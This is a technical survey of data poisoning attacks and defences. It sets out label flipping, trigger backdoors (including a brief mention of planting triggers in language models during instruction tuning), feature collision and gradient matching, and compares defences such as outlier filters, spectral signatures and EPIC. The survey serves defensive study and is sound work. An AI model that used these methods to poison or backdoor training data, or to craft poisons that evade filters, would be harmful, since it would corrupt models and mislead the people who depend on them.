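# Data poisoning defences that work against several kinds of attack, and how far their coverage is known

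## Kinds of poisoning attack and what it means to cover them

Data poisoning is the manipulation of a machine-learning model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. The model learns from examples, so anyone who can add or alter them has some influence over its behaviour. A poison is an example that an attacker has added or altered for this purpose. The US standards agency NIST (2025) reports in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that the first known poisoning attack was in 2006, against a program that generated detection signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed. Developers now often gather training data from the public web, and NIST warns that an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets in use.

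There are hundreds of defences against data poisoning. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on defences against backdoors, which are only one class of poisoning. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) observe in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* that most defences, with a few exceptions, stop only the kind of attack their designers had in mind. Saying that a defence "works against poisoning" therefore means little without specifying the kind of poisoning. An attack family is a group of attacks with the same goal and the same way of building the poison. A defence's coverage is the set of attacks, by family, size and training setting, that it has been shown to work against.

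### Three goals

NIST sorts poisoning attacks by which of three goals the attacker has, following a scheme from *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers. We can illustrate all three goals with an example from Cinà and colleagues' shorter overview, a classifier that sorts photographs into dogs and parrots.

Indiscriminate attacks, also called availability attacks, lower the model's overall accuracy. The attacker might relabel some dog photographs as parrots and some parrot photographs as dogs. This shifts the model's boundary between the two classes, so the model misclassifies ordinary photographs. The victim can usually tell that something is wrong because accuracy on test photographs drops, but only after paying for the training.

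Targeted attacks make the model err on particular, unmodified inputs that the attacker has chosen in advance. For example, a classifier might label one photograph of a dog "parrot" while handling nearly everything else correctly, so a test of overall accuracy would not reveal the attack. Researchers often design the attack around one photograph and then test it on the same photograph. Cinà and colleagues point out in their survey that such an attack is not guaranteed to work if the lighting or camera angle changes slightly. Jagielski and colleagues widened the goal to a whole subpopulation, such as every dog of one breed. These attacks lie somewhere between targeted and indiscriminate ones.

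A backdoor attack makes the model misbehave whenever an input contains a trigger, which can be a pattern, phrase or property. For example, an attacker might put a yellow sticker on a small share of the training photographs and label those photographs "parrot". The trained classifier is accurate on ordinary photographs but labels any dog with a yellow sticker a parrot. The attacker has to tamper with both the training data and the input when the model is used, but does not have to choose the inputs in advance.

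Poisoning attacks can have other goals too. Researchers have built poisons that make a model slower and increase its energy use without reducing its accuracy, and poisons that make its errors fall unfairly on one group of people. Work on defences has concentrated on the three main goals, especially backdoors.

### Simple attacks

A simple attack follows a fixed rule. In the simplest, label flipping, the attacker swaps labels and leaves the photographs unchanged. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule for two classes as y → 1 − y, where y is the correct label, and for more classes as a random draw from the wrong labels. Deep networks have little natural resistance to label flipping. In an experiment the paper describes, networks fitted completely random labels with zero training error, and the standard techniques against overfitting did not prevent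 this.

Flipping labels at random is nonetheless inefficient, because some photographs affect the boundary far more than others. In an optimised attack, the attacker computes which labels to flip. Finding the best set is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient exact method is known, so attackers approximate it, for example by clustering the data to find influential examples.

Trigger attacks also begin with a rule. In BadNets, the 2017 attack that introduced these backdoors, Gu and colleagues pasted a small patch on some training images and changed their labels to the class they wanted. Later attackers varied the trigger, and Cinà and colleagues distinguish three types in their survey. A patch trigger replaces a small block of the input. A functional trigger spreads through the whole image, such as a faint second picture blended in, a sinusoidal signal or a slight warp. A semantic trigger changes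 something meaningful, such as adding sunglasses to a face. A trigger may also be static (the same in every image) or dynamic (computed separately for each one).

If an attacker changes the labels, a person looking through the training set would notice errors such as a stickered dog labelled "parrot". Clean-label attacks avoid this by using poisoned examples whose labels look correct to a human checker. NIST considers these attacks the more realistic threat, because in many systems outsiders can submit data but somebody else labels it. However, clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples to work than backdoors that change the labels.

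Feature collision is a clean-label method for targeted attacks. A deep network first turns an image into a list of internal measurements, its features, and a final layer then classifies the features. Write φ for the part of the network that computes features, z for the dog photograph that the attacker wants misclassified, and x for an ordinary photograph of a parrot. The attacker looks for a faint change δ to the parrot photograph that minimises

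‖φ(x + δ) − φ(z)‖²

while keeping δ too small for a person to notice. The altered photograph still shows a parrot, and its label is right. In feature space it sits on top of the dog. When the victim trains the final layer on it, that layer learns to call this spot "parrot", and the target dog goes along.

The feature collision depends on φ staying fixed, so the attack suits fine-tuning, where the victim downloads a pretrained network and trains only the last part on new data. If the victim trains the entire network, the features change and the collision is lost. The attack also works less well when the attacker does not know φ exactly. The Convex Polytope attack reduces that problem by surrounding the target with several poisons in the feature spaces of several stand-in networks. Zhao and colleagues report that it succeeded half the time with 1% of the training data poisoned, without access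 to the victim's model.

Feature collision is a borderline case of a simple attack, since the attacker solves a small optimisation problem. Cinà and colleagues class it as a heuristic because the attacker doesn't have to work out how training will affect the model, which a fully optimised attack requires.

### Optimised attacks and the two-level problem

In an optimised attack, the attacker computes the poisons by solving an optimisation problem against the victim's model or a stand-in for it. This is difficult because the attacker controls the data but cares about the model that results from training on it. Surveys express this as a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation is nested inside another. The inner one is the victim's training on the poisons, and the outer one is the attacker's choice of poisons, scored on the trained model.

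In symbols, let D be the clean training data, P(δ) the poisons after the attacker has applied the changes δ, and θ the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Let V be a set of validation photographs that the attacker holds, and Δ the changes that the attacker allows, for instance only those too faint to see. The problem is then:

Outer level (attacker): choose δ in Δ to maximise A(V, θ′)

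Inner level (victim): θ′ = the θ that minimises L(D ∪ P(δ), θ)

L is the ordinary training loss, which measures how badly the model fits its data, and A is the attacker's score. Only A changes with the attacker's goal. For an indiscriminate attack, A is the model's loss on clean photographs, which the attacker wants to raise. For a targeted attack, A increases as the model's loss falls on both ordinary photographs with their correct labels and the chosen dog with the label "parrot". A backdoor attacker uses the same score with stickered dogs in place of the chosen one. Cinà and colleagues show that a single formula with adjustable coefficients covers all three.

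An attacker who wants to solve the problem by small steps has to know how the score would change if a poison changed slightly. The poison affects the score only through the trained weights, so calculus gives

dA/dδ = − (∂²L/∂δ∂θ) · (∂²L/∂θ²)⁻¹ · (∂A/∂θ)

with everything evaluated at θ′. Read from the right, the formula asks how the score depends on the weights, how far the minimum of the training loss moves under a push, and how hard each poison pushes. The costly part is the middle term, the inverse of the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with one row and one column for every weight. Its memory grows with the square of the number of weights and the time to invert it with the cube. A network with one million weights, small by present standards, has a Hessian of a trillion entries, or about four terabytes at four bytes each. Doubling the network multiplies the memory by four and the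 time by eight. Each step of the attack also calls for a freshly trained model.

For this reason, exact solutions have been limited to small models such as support vector machines, a classical type of classifier. Some methods avoid writing out the whole Hessian, but in 2022 Cinà and colleagues still judged them too slow for modern networks. Other attackers simplify the problem. Muñoz-González and colleagues traced the gradient backwards through the training run. MetaPoison used techniques from meta-learning, the study of how to tune learning algorithms, and computed its poisons against an ensemble of stand-in networks. It succeeded against Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service. Others train a generator network once and then use it to produce many poisons.

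The most widely used shortcut is gradient matching, or gradient alignment, which Geiping and colleagues introduced in an attack named Witches' Brew. Training moves the weights in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the loss on the current examples, and the gradient gives that direction. The attacker takes a trained stand-in network and computes the gradient that would teach it to call the target dog a parrot. The victim will never train on that mislabelled dog, so the attacker adjusts a batch of correctly labelled photographs, by amounts too small to see, until their gradient points the same way. When the victim trains on these photographs as normal, the model also moves towards the wrong answer on the target.

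This means the attacker does not have to compute the Hessian or retrain repeatedly. It is still an approximation, because the two gradients match at the stand-in's weights but may not match throughout the victim's training. In practice it works on networks that the victim trains from scratch, where feature collision fails. Researchers have since used the same idea for every goal. Souri and colleagues used it to plant backdoors, and Fowl and colleagues used it to lower accuracy in general. An attack's goal and its method of construction can therefore vary independently, so the definition of an attack family has to include both.

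### Three costs

Poisoning attacks differ in the computation they need, the data the attacker must hold to prepare the poisons (such as a surrogate dataset for training a stand-in model), and the share of the victim's training set the attacker must control. These requirements do not rise together, so attacks cannot be ranked on a single scale from simple to complex.

| Attack | Computation | Data the attacker must hold | Share of training set to control |
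|---|---|---|---|
| Random label flipping, to lower accuracy | Almost none | Only the examples to relabel | Often large |
| Patch trigger with changed labels | Almost none | Only the examples to stamp | Small |
| Feature collision | Moderate | The target input and a copy of the feature extractor, or stand-ins for it | Small |
| Gradient matching, for one target | High | The target input and data to train a stand-in model | Small |
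| Faint changes to nearly every example | High | The training set itself | Nearly all |

Random label flipping takes very little computation, but NIST notes that it may need a large percentage of poisons to lower a model's accuracy. Witches' Brew needs few poisons but much more computation. To some extent, an attacker can use fewer poisons by optimising them, or make up for limited computation by using more. An attacker with full knowledge of the model and its data (the white-box case) does not need a surrogate model. One with less knowledge trains a surrogate to stand in for the target and hopes that the poisons transfer, which they do more reliably when the two models are of similar complexity.

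A data-intensive attack requires the attacker to control much of the training set, or to have a lot of their own data to prepare the attack. The most extreme attacks slightly change almost every training example. Feng and colleagues did this with a generator network, and Fowl and colleagues with gradient matching. Each photograph looks untouched and has the correct label, but a network trained on the collection does badly on unaltered photographs. Cinà and colleagues consider this level of control unrealistic for most attackers and find it hardly surprising that poisoning succeeds with it. The owner of the data does have such control, and Fowl and colleagues presented their method as a way for owners to release a dataset that others cannot usefully train on without permission. These attacks are hard to defend against mainly because they leave no clean majority from which the poisoned examples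 would stand out.

How many examples a given share amounts to depends on the size of the dataset. In work that Zhao and colleagues cite, about 100 poisoned examples were enough to plant a trigger phrase in a language model during instruction tuning, the stage at which developers teach a model to follow requests. Language models are trained in several stages, from pre-training on raw text to tuning on human preferences, and an attacker can choose the one with the least data.

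### Where a defender can act

A defender can act at four points. Before training, they can search the data and remove suspicious examples. During training, they can change the learning procedure so that no small group of examples has much influence. After training, they can examine the model for a backdoor, reconstruct the likely trigger, or repair the model by pruning or further training. Once the model is in use, a filter can check each input for a trigger. In the review by Abad and colleagues, nearly 60% of backdoor defences act on the finished model and 33% act during training.

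Defending at each point requires different access. Someone who downloads a ready-made model can't clean its training data, and someone who pays another company to do the training can't change the training procedure. Many methods also assume that the defender has a small set of data they know to be clean, which may be hard to get.

The stage at which a defence acts also limits which attacks it can cover. An indiscriminate attack doesn't alter the inputs the model receives in use, so a filter on those inputs can't detect it. Trigger reconstruction can't work against indiscriminate or targeted poisoning, because neither uses a trigger. An input filter might in principle catch a targeted attack, because the model's answer tends to be unstable around the target, but Cinà and colleagues found no case of anyone trying this. Only the stages before and during training precede the damage whatever the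 attacker's goal, so the broadest defences are most likely to be found there.

### How researchers measure success

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. For a backdoor, the tester puts yellow stickers on 1,000 photographs of dogs and counts how many the model labels "parrot". A targeted attack has only one target input, so the tester has to repeat the whole procedure with many different targets and count the successes. Indiscriminate attacks have no such rate, and their effect appears instead in the clean accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on untampered inputs.

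The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that is poisoned, or M/N for M poisons among N examples. Backdoor researchers most often test at 1% and 5%. Rates are not fully comparable across attacks, because the size of a class can limit how much an attacker poisons. A clean-label attacker who wants the model to answer "parrot" will usually poison only photographs of parrots. In CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small images in 100 classes, each class is 1% of the data.

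A low attack success rate is weak evidence on its own that a defence works, because an attack can also fail when the defence ruins the model. Abad and colleagues ran 15 defences with their default settings against five backdoor attacks. On CIFAR-100 at a 1% poisoning rate, a defence called AIBD held the average attack success rate to 0.1%, but average clean accuracy was 2.9%, barely above the 1% that random guessing would achieve. Some defences lowered accuracy sharply even when the data contained no poison. Several of the methods may well perform better with careful tuning than with default settings, but a real defender does not know which attack to tune for.

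The attack must also succeed when there is no defence, since otherwise the defence has stopped nothing. Two of the five attacks barely worked on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, even without a defence. Tests also need to be repeated, because when Abad and colleagues ran one configuration ten times, the attack success rate fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defences.

### Five senses of "works against several attacks"

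Claims of breadth range from modest to very ambitious. A five-level scale helps to sort them. Each level removes something that a defence at the previous level could rely on.

1. Variants of one trigger. The defence handles a yellow sticker, a blue one, a larger one and one in another corner. The attacks share a construction, and a method that looks for small, fixed, influential patches may catch them all.

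2. Several ways of building a backdoor. The defence also handles blended and warped images, semantic triggers, clean-label poisons and optimised triggers. What counts here is variety more than number. Abad and colleagues note that the warping attack WaNet is hard to see in the image but conspicuous in the network's features, while an attack known as Adap-blend is the other way round. Ten attacks that all hide in the same place make for a weaker test than two that hide in different ones.

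3. Several attacker goals. The defence handles backdoor, targeted and indiscriminate attacks, each in a separate test. It can no longer count on a trigger, nor on a model that behaves well on ordinary inputs. What the attacks still have in common is that some training examples exert an unwelcome influence.

4. Several attacks at once. One training set contains poisons from more than one attack, perhaps by attackers who know nothing of each other. A defence that passed every separate test may still assume that there is a single trigger, a single target class or a single group of odd examples. NIST describes one method that rests on the assumption that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, and it is not obvious what such a method would do with the second strongest.

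5. Adaptive attacks. The attacker knows the defence and designs the poisons to get round it. Against methods that remove outliers, Koh and colleagues placed indiscriminate poisons close together so that none looked isolated. Against Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs triggers, Tang and colleagues added images that carried the trigger and had correct labels, which blurred the link that the method searches for. About 58% of the defences in the review by Abad and colleagues consider an adaptive attacker in some form. A certificate goes further than any such test: it is a proof that a prediction cannot change if at most a stated number of training examples are poisoned, whatever the attacker knows.

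A result at any level holds for the setting where it was obtained and may not hold in others. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) cites benchmark evidence that attack performance varies substantially with the training procedure, the type of network and the dataset. The same is true of defences. In experiments by Abad and colleagues, Metasift, which filters data before training, was the only method that held up on ImageNet-1K, a collection of more than a million photographs. It kept attack success at or below 1% and clean accuracy between roughly 66% and 80%. With the same default settings, its clean accuracy on the much smaller CIFAR-100 was about 12%.

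The levels are also not strictly nested. Abad and colleagues found that a defence that withstands sophisticated attacks does not always stop crude ones. One clustering defence in their experiments left BadNets, the oldest and simplest patch attack, with a success rate of 93.8% on CIFAR-100. Tests of coverage therefore need to include both crude and sophisticated attacks.

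## Removing training examples that look unusual

The oldest general defence against poisoning is to remove training examples that look unusual. A poison must differ from clean data somehow to have an effect, because an example that resembled clean data in every respect would teach the model nothing new. Removing the unusual examples should therefore remove the poisons too. This argument does not depend on triggers, targets or the attacker's goal, so such a filter might cover many attack families. But it can miss poisons that differ from clean data in a way it does not measure, or that look normal individually and are unusual only as a group.

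With all these filters, the defender scores every training example by how unusual it is, discards those with the highest scores and trains on the rest. Most scores compare the example with a reference, such as the average of its class. The defender usually has to estimate that reference from the same data the attacker has poisoned.

### Three ways to measure "unusual"

The simplest score is the distance from the class centre. The defender represents each example as a list of numbers, such as pixel values, word counts or a network's features, and averages these lists within each class. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, analysed two versions. Write x for an example, y for its label and μ_y for the centre of class y. The sphere filter keeps the example only if

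‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y

where r_y is a radius that the defender chooses, for instance so that a fixed share of the class falls outside it. A photograph labelled "parrot" that lies far from the average parrot fails this test. However, most of the ways in which photographs vary have nothing to do with telling parrots from dogs. The slab filter therefore measures distance only along the line that joins the two class centres, and keeps the example if

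|⟨x − μ_y, μ_y − μ_y′⟩| ≤ s_y

where μ_y′ is the centre of the other class, s_y is a second threshold, and the angle brackets stand for the inner product.

A nearest-neighbour label check compares labels as well as positions. In *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) used a neural network to compute each example's features, then found the k other examples with the closest features. They removed the example if its label was not the most common one among those neighbours. This suits feature collision, because the poison is labelled "parrot" but most of its neighbours in feature space are labelled "dog". The check can fail if the poisons are one another's neighbours, so Peri and colleagues advise setting k to more than twice the number of poisons, which a defender can overestimate if the exact number is unknown.

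On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, the label check removed 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons and 0.6% of the clean images, and every attack failed. A distance filter caught 395 of the 800 and stopped half the attacks. Against the Convex Polytope attack, both methods removed nearly all the poisons, but the label check discarded 4.3% of the clean images and the distance filter 9.1%. In both experiments the defender had a feature network trained only on clean data, which someone training from scratch on suspect data would not have.

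Spectral signatures are a filter for backdoors, which Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) introduced in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a network on the whole dataset, poisons included.
2. For each class, compute the features of every example and subtract the class average.
3. Find the direction v along which these centred features vary most (the top singular vector).
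4. Score each example by the square of its centred features' inner product with v.
5. Remove the highest-scoring examples in each class, one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisons expected, and train a new network from scratch.

Training on the poisons helps here. The trigger is a strong clue to the label, so the network learns to amplify it, and the poisons move away from the clean examples in feature space. On raw pixels the method did not work. Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the poisons separate from the clean examples. If ε is the poisons' share of the class and σ² limits the variance of either group in any direction, it is enough that

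‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where the two μ's are the groups' average features. The gap that guarantees separation grows as poisons become rarer. It is about 8σ when poisons make up 10% of the class, 11σ at 5% and 24σ at 1%.

In their experiments on CIFAR-10, the trigger was a single pixel or a small shape, and the poisons carried wrong labels and made up 5% or 10% of one class. One round of removal left between 0 and 57 poisons, and the retrained network's errors on triggered images fell to within two percentage points of a clean network's. Tran and colleagues described the signature as a property of all known backdoor attacks, but the filter mostly missed the clean-label backdoor presented in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019). The poisons in that attack do not visibly contain the trigger. The poisoned class had 800 images, including 100 poisons, and the researchers told the filter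 which class it was and let it flag 135 images. It found no poisons for most pairs of classes and almost half at best. The researchers attributed this to how little the poisons differed from clean images of that class in feature space.

### Bounding the damage from any attack

Steinhardt and colleagues argued that testing a filter against known attacks cannot establish that it is safe against new ones. The space of possible poisons is almost limitless, and an attacker can study the filter before choosing a poison. They therefore calculated a limit on the damage that any attack could do against a given filter on a given dataset.

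Their analysis covers indiscriminate attacks on linear classifiers. The attacker knows the filter and the n clean examples, and adds εn poisons. Let F be the set of all possible examples that would pass the filter. The derivation starts from the model's loss on test data, which is close to its loss on the clean training data if the dataset is large enough. Including the poisons can only increase the total, because loss is never negative. Assuming also that the filter removes no clean examples that matter much, the worst-case test loss is at most roughly

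min over θ of [ (1/n) · L(D, θ) + ε · max over (x, y) in F of ℓ(θ; x, y) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, D the clean data, L the total loss on D and ℓ the loss on one example. The maximum is over single examples because, for any fixed model, the attacker can do no better than repeat the worst example that passes the filter. This makes the bound practical to compute. An algorithm finds that worst example, adjusts the model to fit it a little better, and repeats. The examples it collects form a usable attack, so the algorithm produces both an upper bound and an attack to compare with it.

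They applied this to a combined sphere and slab filter. The filter held up well on two image tasks, telling handwritten 1s from 7s (MNIST-1-7) and telling dogs from fish (Dogfish). Even when the attacker added poisons equal to 30% of the clean data, no attack they tried raised test error above 4%. The calculated upper limits were 7% and 10%. On IMDB, a set of reviews to classify as positive or negative, poisons equal to only 3% of the data raised error from 12% to 23%. The IMDB data record the presence of nearly 90,000 different words, most of them irrelevant to the classification, which gives an attacker many ways to make harmful poisons that pass the filter. Label flipping failed against the same filter on the same data, so a defender who had tested only that attack would have thought the filter safe.

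These results also overstate how well the filter would work in practice, because it used the true class centres, which a real defender does not know. When Steinhardt and colleagues estimated the centres from the poisoned data, the 30% attack raised error from 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish. A tight cluster of poisons moved the estimated centre of its class. This rotated the line between the centres, and the slab with it, until the filter accepted poisons far outside the original limits. The two image datasets remained safe with 5% poisons or fewer.

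The bound requires a convex loss, meaning one with a single lowest value that training can find, so it does not extend to neural networks. Computing it also requires clean data. Steinhardt and colleagues offered it as a way to assess a filter during design, not as a guarantee for a system in use.

### Poisons designed to pass the filter

A year later, the same researchers' *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five common filters. Two were the sphere and slab filters, with centres estimated from the poisoned data. The third removed examples far from their fifth-nearest neighbour, ignoring labels. The fourth removed examples poorly captured by the few directions that account for most of the data's variation. The fifth removed examples with a high loss under a model trained on all the data, so it partly judged examples by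 their role in training. Each filter discarded 5% of every class.

The filters defeated every existing attack that Koh and colleagues tried. None of those attacks had been designed with filtering in mind, so the researchers built new ones. They placed the poisoned examples close together and computed their positions under the constraint that each one had to pass the filters.

Placing poisons close together works against filters that rely on a few nearby points, because an example with several near-copies has close neighbours however far the whole group is from the clean data. A cluster also pulls the main directions of variation towards itself and pushes the model to fit the poisons, which lowers their loss. Koh and colleagues proved that, for two common types of linear classifier with two classes, any result that an attacker can achieve with many different poisons inside fixed, convex limits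 is also achievable with copies of just two, one per class. Removing duplicates would not solve the problem, because the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy.

The sphere and slab filters are harder to fool this way, since a small cluster hardly moves a class average. For these the attacker relies on the constraint. The researchers solved the resulting optimisation problem in three ways:

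- The influence attack moves the poisons step by step in the direction that most increases test error, and pulls them back inside the filter's limits after each step.
- The KKT attack, named after a set of mathematical conditions for an optimum, starts by choosing a bad model and then calculates poisons that will make training arrive at it.
- The min-max attack develops the earlier algorithm for the bound. It keeps adding the permitted example that the current model fits worst, provided that the chosen bad model would fit it well.

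The second and third attacks avoid much of the computation needed to solve the two-level problem. On the Enron emails, the influence attack took 286 minutes to reach 17% error, and the KKT attack took 27 seconds.

Koh and colleagues then ran the new attacks with poisons equal to 3% of the clean data:

| Dataset | Task | Test error without poisons | Test error with poisons, after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
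| IMDB | Positive or negative review | 12% | 29% |
| Enron | Spam or ordinary email | 3% | 24% |
| MNIST | Ten handwritten digits | 7.5% | About 14% |
| Dogfish | Dog or fish | 1% | 8% |
| MNIST-1-7 | Handwritten 1 or 7 | 0.7% | Almost unchanged |

The error given for IMDB and Enron is the error under the most effective of the five filters, so the attacker did not need to know which filter the defender would choose. On ten-digit MNIST, the researchers tested only the sphere and loss filters. Under the best filters, the influence attack on Enron produced 18% error when its poisoned examples were clustered, compared with about 11% when the researchers let the attack spread them out.

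The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. Without the test data, the min-max attack still raised error on Enron to 19%. The loss filter became much more effective when the defender trained in a way the attacker had not foreseen, while the other four filters gained little. All the models were linear, and Koh and colleagues left open whether the attacks would work as well on neural networks. They did not test Peri and colleagues' label check. Placing poisoned points close together should defeat that check only if the cluster is large enough to win the vote, which a large k would prevent.

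### Poisons that already look ordinary

Some attacks pass outlier filters without being designed to. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) tested a filter against their gradient-matching attack in *Witches' Brew*. They poisoned 2,000 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, all from one class of 5,000, so 40% of that class was poisoned.

When the filter removed the most unusual 10% of images, it removed an average of 248 poisons and 252 clean images. These add up to 500, so the 10% must refer to the poisoned class, not the whole dataset. Removing 500 images from that class at random would remove 200 poisons on average. When the filter removed 20%, it caught 467 poisons, compared with 400 expected by chance. It did slightly better than random removal, but 1,752 poisons remained after the smaller cut and 1,533 after the larger one. In other experiments with the same type of network, the attack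 succeeded about 90% of the time with only 500 poisons.

This result occurs because gradient matching, unlike feature collision, does not need to move each poison away from its own class in feature space. Geiping and colleagues found that the poisons' distances from the class centre were distributed like those of clean images, and that the poisons did not cluster around the target. A distance filter therefore has almost no difference to detect, and the mismatch that the label check relies on is missing.

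### Tests from 2025 and 2026

These filters have had very uneven results on new kinds of data. *CatBack* describes a backdoor for tabular data, such as customer records. In 2025 experiments on this backdoor, the spectral signatures filter failed to detect or remove the poisons in more than 75% of cases, and lower poisoning rates made detection harder. The researchers note that the filter could spot the cruder triggers of earlier attacks on such data.

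The filter's performance also depends on its settings. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applied it to models that process computer code and tested it with different numbers of directions of variation. At a 1% poisoning rate, using more directions stopped all the attacks, but at higher rates, using fewer worked better. The best setting therefore depends on the poisoning rate, which a defender does not normally know. Removing 15% of the data generally worked better than removing 10%.

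Filters that look for clusters have done well against fixed triggers. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) tested one on recordings of spoken commands, with triggers such as a clap, a whistle or a dog's bark. In most scenarios the filter removed over 98% of the poisons, and it never removed more than 8% of the clean recordings. But a filter can remove nearly all the poisons and still leave enough for the attack to work. A few dozen were enough to raise the attack success rate sharply, and in one test 54 remained after the filter had removed 99%.

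Other work tries to improve the old filters by combining them. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026) combines spectral signatures with activation clustering, which divides each class's features into groups and looks for a suspicious one. Abad and colleagues found that clustering alone can fail even against BadNets, a crude attack.

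Clean-label poisons remain harder to filter out. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) counts them among the most troublesome threats, because they lie close to legitimate data and so defeat simple label checks and ordinary spectral filters. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites similar evidence from Metasift's developers, who tried five criteria for picking out clean data on CIFAR-10. Several of the criteria did worse than random selection against at least one attack. Professional annotators also missed over 86% of the poisons that had altered content but correct labels.

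Even gradient-matching poisons can be detected if the defender has a more reliable reference to compare against than the suspect dataset itself. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) describes a statistical test that detected the Witches' Brew attack, but the experiments compared a clean training set with a poisoned version of it, and few defenders have both. Han and colleagues instead assume that an expert has confirmed a few training examples as clean and a few as poisoned. Their method computes features with a network trained on a separate dataset, then flags examples that resemble the confirmed poisons more than the confirmed clean ones.

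On CIFAR-10, the new method found at least 480 of 500 poisons from each of three targeted attacks, including gradient matching, while discarding less than 2% of the training data. Attack success was at most 5%. Against four clean-label backdoors, the only competing method with a significantly lower attack success rate discarded so much data that the model's accuracy fell below 50%. However, the new method can be used only once someone has found a few of the attacker's poisons, which is a demanding condition.

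## Removing examples by their effect on training

Outlier filters can miss poisons that look like the rest of their class, but a poison must still change what the model learns for the attack to succeed. Some defences therefore look for signs of that change, such as the direction in which an example pushes the model's weights, how quickly the model learns the example, or whether a group of examples all push the model towards the same wrong answer. If an attack cannot work without producing such a sign, an attacker cannot hide the sign without weakening the attack.

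### Isolated gradients

Each training example has its own gradient, which gives the direction in which it pushes the model's weights. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, start from what a targeted attack has to achieve with these gradients. The M poisons have to supply the push that the dog photograph z would give if the victim trained on it with the label "parrot", so throughout training

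∇ℓ(z, "parrot"; θ) ≈ (1/M) · Σ ∇ℓ(x_i + δ_i, "parrot"; θ)

where ℓ is the loss on one example, θ the model's weights, and the sum runs over the poisons, each a parrot photograph x_i with a faint change δ_i. Gradient matching aims for this directly. Feature collision achieves it indirectly, because when the victim trains only the last layer, matching the target's features also matches its gradient.

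Many poisons contribute little. Yang and colleagues tested combinations of 500 poisons to find the smallest subset that still made the attack succeed. The attack needed only 40 of them (8%) when the victim trained the whole network from scratch, but about 90% when the victim trained only the last layer. The researchers explain that a faint change can bring only some photographs' gradients close to the target's, and that this is harder for a whole network because its gradient has far more dimensions.

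The effective poisons start from different photographs, and their gradients approach the target's gradient in different ways. Early in training, their gradients therefore don't resemble each other or those of ordinary parrot photographs. The gradients of the ineffective poisons stay in larger groups within their own class.

The defence, called EPIC, removes isolated examples while the model is training:

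1. Train on all the data for a warm-up period, which is 10 to 30 passes through the data when training from scratch.
2. In each class, choose a fixed share of the examples, between 10% and 30%, as representatives (medoids). Choose them so that every example's gradient is as close as possible to that of some representative.
3. Assign every example to its nearest representative.
4. Delete any representative that has no example assigned to it except itself.
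5. Continue training on the remaining data, and repeat steps 2 to 4 every few passes.

In symbols, step 2 looks for the set S of representatives that minimises

Σ_i min over j in S of ‖g_i − g_j‖

where g_i is the gradient of example i. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so EPIC adds representatives one at a time, always taking the one that helps most. It also uses only the gradient at the input to the last layer, which costs little more to compute than the loss. Yang and colleagues compared this rule with simply dropping the examples that had the highest loss or on which the model was least confident. Those simpler rules removed more clean images and missed many of the effective poisons.

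EPIC was tested on CIFAR-10 against four attacks, including Bullseye Polytope and Sleeper Agent. Bullseye Polytope refines the Convex Polytope attack by placing the target near the centre of the poisons in feature space. Sleeper Agent is Souri and colleagues' backdoor version of gradient matching.

| Attack | What the victim trains | Attack success, without and with EPIC | Clean accuracy, without and with EPIC |
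|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | Whole network, from scratch | 45% → 1% | 95.0% → 90.3% |
| Sleeper Agent | Whole network, from scratch | 79% → 12% | 94.4% → 88.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer only | 86% → 1% | 94.7% → 94.8% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Whole network, from a pretrained start | 80% → 0% | 92.2% → 92.4% |
| Feature collision | Last layer only | 40% → 0% | 94.7% → 94.8% |

A larger share of representatives lowers both attack success and accuracy. Against gradient matching, a share of 10% gave 2.3% attack success and 92.5% accuracy, while a share of 30% gave 0.7% attack success and 87.1% accuracy. In the same test, spectral signatures, the outlier filter, gave 10% attack success and 93.0% accuracy. Yang and colleagues also proved that, under a technical condition on the loss, training with EPIC reduces the loss at nearly the same rate as training on all the data. The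 proof does not guarantee that EPIC removes the poisons.

Other researchers have since found a larger loss of accuracy with EPIC. In *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024) trained only the last layer of a pretrained network, using 500 images that the network had not seen, 14% of them poisoned. EPIC stopped every attack, but accuracy fell from 89% to between 70% and 74%. With a 30% share of representatives, accuracy fell to between 16% and 33%. De Gaspari and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier experiments' unusual set-up, in which the victim retrained the last layer on the full CIFAR-10 training set. With only 50 images per class, deleting isolated images probably leaves too few to learn from.

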